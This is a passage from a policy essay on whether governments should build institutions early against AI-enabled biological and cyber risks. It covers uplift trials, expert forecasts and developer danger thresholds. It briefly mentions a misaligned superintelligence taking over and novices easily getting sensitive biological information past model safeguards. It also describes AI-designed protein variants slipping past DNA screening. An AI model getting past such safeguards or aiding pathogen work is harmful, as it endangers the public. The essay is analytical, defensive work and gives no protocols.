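In Bostrom's example of a very short interval, a biology laboratory publishes a result in *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to switch on intense surveillance and policing, but a system capable of that would take many years to build.

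The Cold War is his evidence that agreement is slow. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. They could have greatly reduced the risk by giving up most of their weapons, which would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. This is good evidence that a clear danger does not guarantee an agreement, but weaker evidence for starting early. The superpowers had decades of warning and still failed, so lack of time can't have been the main obstacle, and a few more years of diplomacy might have changed little.

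Bostrom's better argument for acting early is about the politics that would follow an attack. He expects that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if this would prevent another attack. Without a disaster that makes the danger undeniable, the will to act may never appear. A government that waits for proof could therefore end up with either no regulator or a very harsh one.

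### Opportunities that close

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some useful steps are possible only before a rapid transition. They doubt that even superintelligent AI would dramatically speed up the negotiation of new treaties and institutions, which can take years. Officials also need time to learn the background to the decisions they will face, and may be unable to catch up once the transition begins.

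Elections and appointments have a similar lag. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing one can take months or years. If technology moved ten times as fast as normal, a president elected to a four-year term would preside over forty years' worth of change. Voters and company boards would have chosen most of the people in charge without knowing what the job would involve.

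Early decisions can also set precedents. The norms states are now forming for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. This durability is also a reason for caution, because a badly drafted treaty could last just as long.

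### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may be willing to share power only while neither knows who will get it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty the veil of ignorance, a phrase best known from the philosopher John Rawls. In their example, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Before either wins, both could agree that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits, because each would rather be sure of 20% of all power and resources than have a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

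The sure share and the gamble both average 20%, so the preference depends on the first part of a fortune being worth more to its owner than the last. Suppose, as an illustration, that a share is worth its square root. A 20% chance of everything is then worth 0.2, the same as a sure 4% (because √0.04 = 0.2). The rival, with an 80% chance of winning, would accept a sure 64%. Between them they need only 68% of the total to prefer a deal to the race, which leaves 32% to bargain over. If one side has a probability p of winning, the amount left to bargain over is

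1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when the race is even, 32% when one side has an 80% chance of winning, less than 10% when it has a 95% chance, and zero when the winner is known. The opportunity therefore shrinks gradually as one side pulls ahead, and negotiators who wait until the last moment will have little left to offer.

Overconfidence could end the chance of a deal much sooner. If both sides believed they had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least a 64% share, and no division could satisfy both. A deal would also have to hold after the race, when a winner with overwhelming power could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very hard, though they think AI could help.

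They apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will work harder to keep it.

The argument applies best to technologies that a state or company hopes will give it an advantage over rivals. For example, two nuclear powers might accept inspections of first-strike weapons while each fears that the other will get them first. The argument gives governments no reason to hurry with controls on homemade pathogens, because none of them expects to gain an advantage if such weapons spread. The case for early controls on these pathogens depends instead on governments having little warning of the danger.

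### What an early regulator would not know

The main difficulty with acting early is what technology policy researchers call the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

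*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives examples of legislators acting before they knew how a technology would develop. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold seemed sensible when legislators passed the bill in the summer of 2024. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. But if the governor hadn't vetoed the bill, legislators would have needed a new one to change the threshold.

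A bad rule can do more harm if it lasts than if it quickly becomes irrelevant. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency". Although he puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80–90% and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat, he is reluctant to regulate because he doesn't know what the AI industry will look like. AI companies might sell a cheap commodity, as utilities do, or they might dominate the economy as Standard Oil dominated the oil industry. In the second case, open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, could be an important check on the companies' power, and rules written now might destroy that check. Ball also accepts that open models could turn out to be terrible. He fears that by writing ambitious rules we would "lock ourselves into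 some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the world we wanted to avoid.

Ball's change of mind shows what a government can gain by waiting. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. The year's delay gave him better evidence and a bill he preferred. If technology were moving ten times as fast, the same delay would cover a decade of normal progress, and waiting for better evidence would be much riskier.

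Ball mainly objects to big steps. He thinks governments can do small things now, and in the White House he worked on rules that would require companies making DNA to order to check their customers and screen the sequences. A small agency with few powers would be easier to correct than a detailed licensing regime, but it could still inherit a mistake from the law that created it. The European Union's AI Act lets officials update many details, but the choice to regulate models rather than the companies that make them is written into the law itself. Winter and Bullock write that it is often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one that must meet all the Act's requirements. Ball, too, would rather regulate companies.

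### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's ability to cope with harm, which they call resilience, than restrict who can have powerful AI. They argue that regulators can't work out the risks of AI before people use it, and that restrictions create a single point of failure. If someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on keeping such models scarce would have few other defences.

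Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that restrictions on AI would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Their main precedent is software security, where automated tools that anyone could download have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools well, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Early worms caused billions of dollars of damage and teenagers took down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government help might have reduced the harm. They contrast this with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption, which included export controls and a criminal investigation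 of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The precedent is less reassuring for pathogens, since nobody can repair a human body as quickly as a web browser. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to act now by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures are also restrictions that somebody has to enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting AI companies, but on regulating dangerous innovations they are much closer to the people who want to build institutions early. They also acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, so slow adoption doesn't guarantee a long warning about weapons.

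Resilience also takes time to build, because governments have to pass laws, find money, get agencies to work together and set up early-warning systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not good at this and has invested too little. A few months' delay from restrictions would help a defence programme that was a few months from completion, but would do little for one that nobody had started.

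Narayanan and Kapoor also object in principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know the odds, but it does not favour waiting, because a decision to wait also depends on a guess about how much warning there will be. If nobody can estimate the odds, a government has reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse and would be useful whether or not the danger is real.

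### Leaving the problem to superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence soon see no point in first building institutions to regulate other dangerous technologies. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence (one that does not share human aims) would take over and make those institutions useless, while an aligned one could design better institutions than humans can. They conclude that alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

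MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, extra spending on finding drugs by hand would achieve little if AI is about to make the search much faster. They also concede that preparing for nanotechnology now has limited value, because it will probably arrive late in a rapid transition. They still think a few people should develop expertise in it, since it could affect other problems. Nanotechnology includes atomically precise manufacturing, which could be very dangerous, so even a serious danger can be a poor reason to build an institution today.

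They reply that some other dangers, possibly including highly destructive technologies, will arrive before any AI that can manage them. They also argue that people could use less advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restrain them. Officials might also be slow to adopt the best AI, or might ignore advice they disliked.

The reply about timing is convincing for engineered pathogens if AI can help someone make one long before it can organise the world's defences. That seems likely, because helping to make a pathogen requires far less than detecting outbreaks, producing vaccines and persuading governments to cooperate. The case for leaving things to superintelligence is better for the details of regulation. A superintelligent adviser could perhaps rewrite a regulator's technical standards in an afternoon, but a legislature or treaty would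 still have to provide the legal authority to enforce them.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects a period, probably of years, between the widespread use of human-level AI and superintelligence. He thinks it is too early to write policies for superintelligence, because nobody knows enough about it and such proposals will not be politically viable until human-level AI is widespread. But he fears that by then mass unemployment, international conflict and overwhelmed legislatures will make good decisions much harder. A shock might persuade politicians to act but come too late for the state to develop the ability to do so. He therefore wants to strengthen governments now and write the policies later.

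### Doing part of the work early

Building an institution takes several stages, and a government can complete some of them in advance. Suppose, again for illustration, that a three-year build consists of a year to reach agreement, six months to pass the law, a year to recruit staff and six months to begin work. The table shows how much work would remain when a warning came.

| Approach | Done before the danger is clear | Left to do | Warning needed |
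|---|---|---|---|
| State capacity without binding rules | Recruitment and preparation | Agreement and legislation | 18 months |
| A law with a trigger but no staff | Agreement and legislation | Recruitment and preparation | 18 months |
| Standby powers with trained staff | All four stages | Activation | Days or weeks |

With one year of warning, either of the first two approaches would leave the regulator six months late. Doing both would leave only activation.

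Winter and Bullock want governments to build capacity now and put off heavy regulation. They think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on collecting information, testing models and hiring experts, including a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable for a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history. They expect the burden on companies to be small. For example, an American reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

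Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation, but they recommend many of the same measures. They call transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government "no regret" policies, useful however AI develops. Because of this agreement, building capacity is the easiest part of the early work to defend. Winter and Bullock concede that agencies with greater capacity might be tempted to regulate too soon, but model testing and whistleblower protections are hard to use to oppress people.

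The weakness of building capacity without binding rules is that it assumes legislators will have time to grant the necessary powers after experts raise the alarm. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Congress might act much faster after a disaster, but a regulator set up then would be too late to prevent the first attack, which could be catastrophic with some pathogens.

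A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that brings a rule or power into force. It lets people agree on a response before they agree on whether the danger is real. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing one to mark the start of a rapid transition, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each advance might look too small to justify action. They also suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

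A trigger works only if a measurable sign comes early enough and somebody reports it. Anthropic announced only in November that it had met its acceleration threshold. If its mid-July models already met it, as METR finds plausible, nearly four months passed before the announcement, a third of the warning interval in the tenfold example. A sudden discovery like Szilard's might give no measurable sign, and legislators can't write a specific trigger for a weapon that nobody has imagined. A general trigger based on the pace of research would at least show when such surprises had become more likely.

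Standby powers need the least warning because the law and the staff already exist, but they are also the easiest to abuse. Bostrom discusses building a surveillance system and leaving most of its capabilities unused until an emergency, and he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intended to use it that way. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and giving each official only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

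Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for fear of abuse. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. To them, the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

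A standby power is harder to use for oppression if its scope is narrow. An official who could only suspend sales of one kind of DNA synthesiser for ninety days would have little means of oppressing anybody, unlike an official with access to cameras in every home. Narrow powers also address some of the concerns of Kapoor and Narayanan, who consider an intervention more extraordinary if it bypasses normal government, as an emergency order does. A legislature that debates a power in advance and sets its limits avoids much of that problem, though it has to predict roughly what the emergency will require.

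Expiry clauses end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. They limit the damage from a bad early rule, which is Ball's main worry, but they don't reduce the build time. They work well only if legislators know by the expiry date whether they still need the rule, and a lack of attacks could easily mislead them. In the earlier example of tenfold yearly growth in capable actors, the chance of any attack in the first three years was only about 1%. A three-year law would therefore almost certainly come up for renewal after three quiet years, just before the danger became serious. Legislators could reduce this problem by basing renewal on tests of what people and AI systems can do, rather than on the number of attacks so far. They could also let the restrictions expire but keep the staff, since a government can restore a rule much faster if the people who enforced it are still there.

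## Experiments and expert forecasts on AI help with biological weapons

Renewing a law on the basis of tests works only if the tests measure the right thing. For engineered pathogens, they should measure uplift, which is how much AI help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In the attack model, uplift matters mainly because it adds to the number of capable actors. Researchers have measured it with written tests and in a working laboratory, with very different results.

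### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. They randomly assign each volunteer to work with or without AI, which should balance talent and experience between the groups. The control group can still use the internet, because an attacker could too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that early sceptics thought chatbots could tell people only what a search engine would have found, and a control group with internet access tests that claim. The researchers also state in advance which result will count as success, so that they can't look through dozens of measurements afterwards and report the best one.

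The result is usually a ratio:

uplift ratio = success rate with AI / success rate with the internet only

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a non-profit, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Seventy-seven could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 could use only the internet.

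The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants succeeded only if they completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

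Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Some results suggested that AI had helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did it about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Because so few people had completed everything, the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

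### What a null result of this size excludes

Only nine people succeeded, so the main result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for its uplift ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62 (the pooled analysis has the same upper limit by coincidence). AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or done anything in between.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

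The trial is evidence against a very large effect. Even an uplift ratio of 2.62 would have raised the success rate to only about 17%. Nothing in these results suggests that AI in mid-2025 was turning novices into capable actors on anything near the thousandfold scale in the attack model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports "some confidence there was not a large effect", along with signs of modest help.

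Completing the core tasks also fell far short of making a weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the stages into a single project. A 5% success rate therefore doesn't mean that one novice in twenty could build a dangerous virus. The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have training, for whom AI might be more useful.

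The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best experimental evidence on novices is more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Written tests give a more alarming picture

The result surprised many experts because AI had been doing so well on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published in 2025. Test-takers read descriptions of laboratory work that has gone wrong and say what to do about it. When SecureBio gave parts of the test to about three dozen leading virologists, they scored 22% on average, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By early 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%. OpenAI's o3, released in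 2025, had already beaten 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

Novices also do much better on in silico (computer-based) biology tasks when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of such tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

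The ratio is large partly because the control group did so badly. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that overall accuracy with AI was only about 17%. The sample was also small, and only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests. AI working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with AI scored 28%, about half the score of the latest models. The novices were evidently not getting, or not accepting, the models' best answers.

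AI companies and governments have also mostly tested written plans and protocols rather than laboratory work. Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues report that AI improved the plans enough to contribute to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Such trials typically had eight to ten participants. In 2026 Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its Mythos Preview model than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

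Developers still use the Virology Capabilities Test. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed the Beam model among the highest scorers on the questions that need no images. The report describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A high score can still be a useful early warning, because a model without the knowledge could hardly coach anyone. But most leading models now do well, so the test is no longer a source of reassurance, and it can't show how much danger there is.

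### Why high scores did not help the novices more

A test question is easier than the same problem in a laboratory because the expert who wrote it has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the right technical language. In the laboratory, novices have to do all this themselves and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that many novices lacked the background to spot a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question.

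The participants may also have used AI poorly. They had four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. But heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using AI more might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

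The models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND to find out how much this mattered. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants began that task by choosing components and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

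According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them finished the task. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore closer to 41% (12 in 29) than to 21% (12 in 56). The original analysis had suggested that most people failed at the lab work because it counted all 56 who had requested the right components. Many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones, and others had chosen the wrong method.

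The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis still undermines the most comforting interpretation of the trial, that AI gave novices the information they needed and they failed for lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but only another trial could establish whether better advice leads more novices to finish the work.

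### Tacit knowledge and AI coaching

The main argument against expecting large uplift is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through experience and find hard to write down. Its best-known defender is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces her work on how tacit knowledge and organisational problems have held back states and terrorists who tried to acquire biological weapons. On this view, even very good written instructions are only a small part of what a weapons programme needs.

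AI might supply some kinds of tacit knowledge more easily than others. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill such as steady hands, and knowledge spread across a team. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter a competition to engineer living systems. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers less protection than many people assume.

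The Active Site trial supports them on basic skills. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher or AI. AI also seemed to help most with this task. The AI group fell behind only in completing DNA assembly, the task on which the models had often given wrong advice on paper. If physical skill had been the main obstacle, we would expect a pattern closer to the opposite. People can evidently learn some "tacit" skills from videos, and a model that can examine a photograph and suggest what went wrong might teach a little more.

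The trial is much less informative about teams and whole programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues that the hard part is joining many stages together and keeping an organisation running. The trial's organisers removed these difficulties by providing the laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks. If the article is right, better advice on each stage would still leave most would-be attackers without a weapon. The article recommends that governments concentrate on stopping people from acquiring expertise and combining the stages, instead of regulating each new technology by default.

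Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply with the case of the Norwegian terrorist Breivik, who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make his explosive. His case shows that a determined person can complete a long technical project without an organisation behind him. But a single case in chemistry is weak evidence of how many people could do the same in biology. AI coaching probably does make it easier to acquire basic skills and judgement that experts could put into words. No published trial has tested whether it can make up for a missing organisation.

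### The time a trial takes

Trial results also arrive late. In a post for METR (2026), one of the Active Site organisers wrote that the trial had needed the full attention of four people for over a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. A regulator that waited for such a trial before acting would have missed the one-year warning interval in the earlier tenfold example.

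The organiser thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run trials well, not money, since a leading set of biology test questions cost more than the trial. The organiser proposes permanent teams that would run a trial about every six months, with written tests in between to give a quick but imperfect measure of each new model's abilities. Setting up such teams would be a small example of building an institution early. Designing tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting took much of the year, and a permanent team could keep most of that work ready for the next model.

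He also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters that block dangerous biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, and using them early gives developers time to fix the ones that wrongly refuse legitimate scientists. In 2025, well before the Active Site results were available, several companies adopted stronger precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices. Waiting for proof is more tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release than when it has published the model's weights, which it cannot take back.

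### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Safeguards can also cover the materials an attacker would need. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences resembling known hazards. AI can now design proteins that work like a known one but have a different sequence, so the software might miss them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied how serious this weakness was and tried to fix it.

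Researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The variants existed only as computer files, and thousands got past the screening software. The researchers worked with four DNA companies to test and improve the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary by the senior author Eric Horvitz. The improved software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. Nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked as real proteins, so the study measured a weakness in the software without showing that anybody could have exploited it.

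This case is encouraging for people who want to build institutions early. The update came quickly because screening was already routine and the researchers knew which companies to approach. But the updated software still missed 3% of the most dangerous sequences, and it works by comparing orders with known hazards. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the next challenge is to predict dangerous proteins that do not exist yet. Screening also can't stop customers who order from companies that don't screen, so governments have begun to write rules for DNA orders.

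### What forecasters expect

Governments have to rely on judgement to estimate how likely an attack is, because neither trials nor screening studies can measure this. The most systematic attempt to collect such judgements is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

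The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column, which is not part of the study, assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for ten years.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
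| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most capable models private and prevent users from bypassing the built-in refusals. Major economies would also have to make DNA companies screen their customers and orders. The median expert expected these safeguards together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). Even if every such epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year, and the worst pathogens could kill far more.

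These estimates are the most direct evidence that early regulation of biological risks could be worthwhile, because all of these measures can be in place before an attack. But they are still only expert opinion, since no one has been able to check them against real epidemics. The experts' record on related questions is mixed. Most thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but o3 already had when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

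Experts underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the Active Site results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

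The later survey also gives reason to doubt the 1.5% figure. By then AI had matched top virologists on the test, so anyone who shared the earlier panel's view should have put the risk for 2028 at around 1.5%. Instead the median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though the new question counted epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The two panels had different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But respondents to the first survey may well have treated success on the test as a sign of much broader abilities, which the real model turned out not to have.

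Forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the people in the later survey put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Learning the trial results brought the answers closer together, and among the 65 people who replied again, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that half the AI group succeeded in a repeat of the trial, the median forecast of the risk rose to 1.3%. Respondents expected much lower success rates, of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They made those predictions before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure came from bad advice that newer models have partly stopped giving.

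DNA screening would be useful even if the added risk from AI were a tenth of the median forecast, because it also guards against attackers who never use AI. A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models is harder to justify with such uncertain forecasts, because it would restrict many legitimate users and, if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, would gain only a few months. It is also the only safeguard in the forecast that a government cannot add later for models already released. Screening could be introduced at any time and would apply to all new DNA orders, regardless of which models people had already downloaded.

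## How fast dangerous capabilities have appeared and spread in released AI systems

The record of released models offers a check on Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that restricting AI would gain only a few months. It is also the best evidence on how long the warning interval is in practice, at least when the danger is an ability of the AI system itself. The interval depends on two lengths of time:

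warning interval = time from first appearance to wide availability − time before decision-makers find out

If an ability becomes widely available eight months after a model first has it, and officials learn of it after two months, they have six months to act. They have more than eight months if somebody predicts the ability before a model has it.

### When developers declared their models dangerous

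AI companies' announcements are the main public record of when dangerous abilities first appeared. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area the company tracks. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | An expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat without human help |
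| Cybersecurity | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal |

OpenAI first applied the High rating for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

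OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating for its models rose from High to Critical in just under seven months. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

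Anthropic similarly separates known weapons from new ones. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. OpenAI's latest biology rating is still High. Both companies therefore think their models could help people make existing weapons, but neither has found its models capable enough to help invent worse ones.

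These are largely self-assessments. OpenAI wrote its own thresholds. Outside experts contribute, but the company decides whether a model has met them. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also judged for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

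The thresholds leave a lot of room for judgement. In another post, OpenAI described a High model as one that might develop working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws. That sounds much like Critical, which differs mainly in how many systems the model can break into and how little human help it needs. The baseline for a High rating in biology is the tools available in 2021, whereas the control group in an uplift trial can use today's internet, so a model could merit the rating and still show little uplift in a trial. A company might also underrate a model to avoid adding safeguards, or overrate it out of caution, so the dates could be off by months in either direction.

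Outside testers agree that AI's cyber abilities have improved quickly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which timed hacking tasks by how long they take people, with help from ten security professionals. The length of task that AI could succeed at half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured some of the largest jumps since its testing began in 2023 in two models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

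### How soon open-weight models catch up

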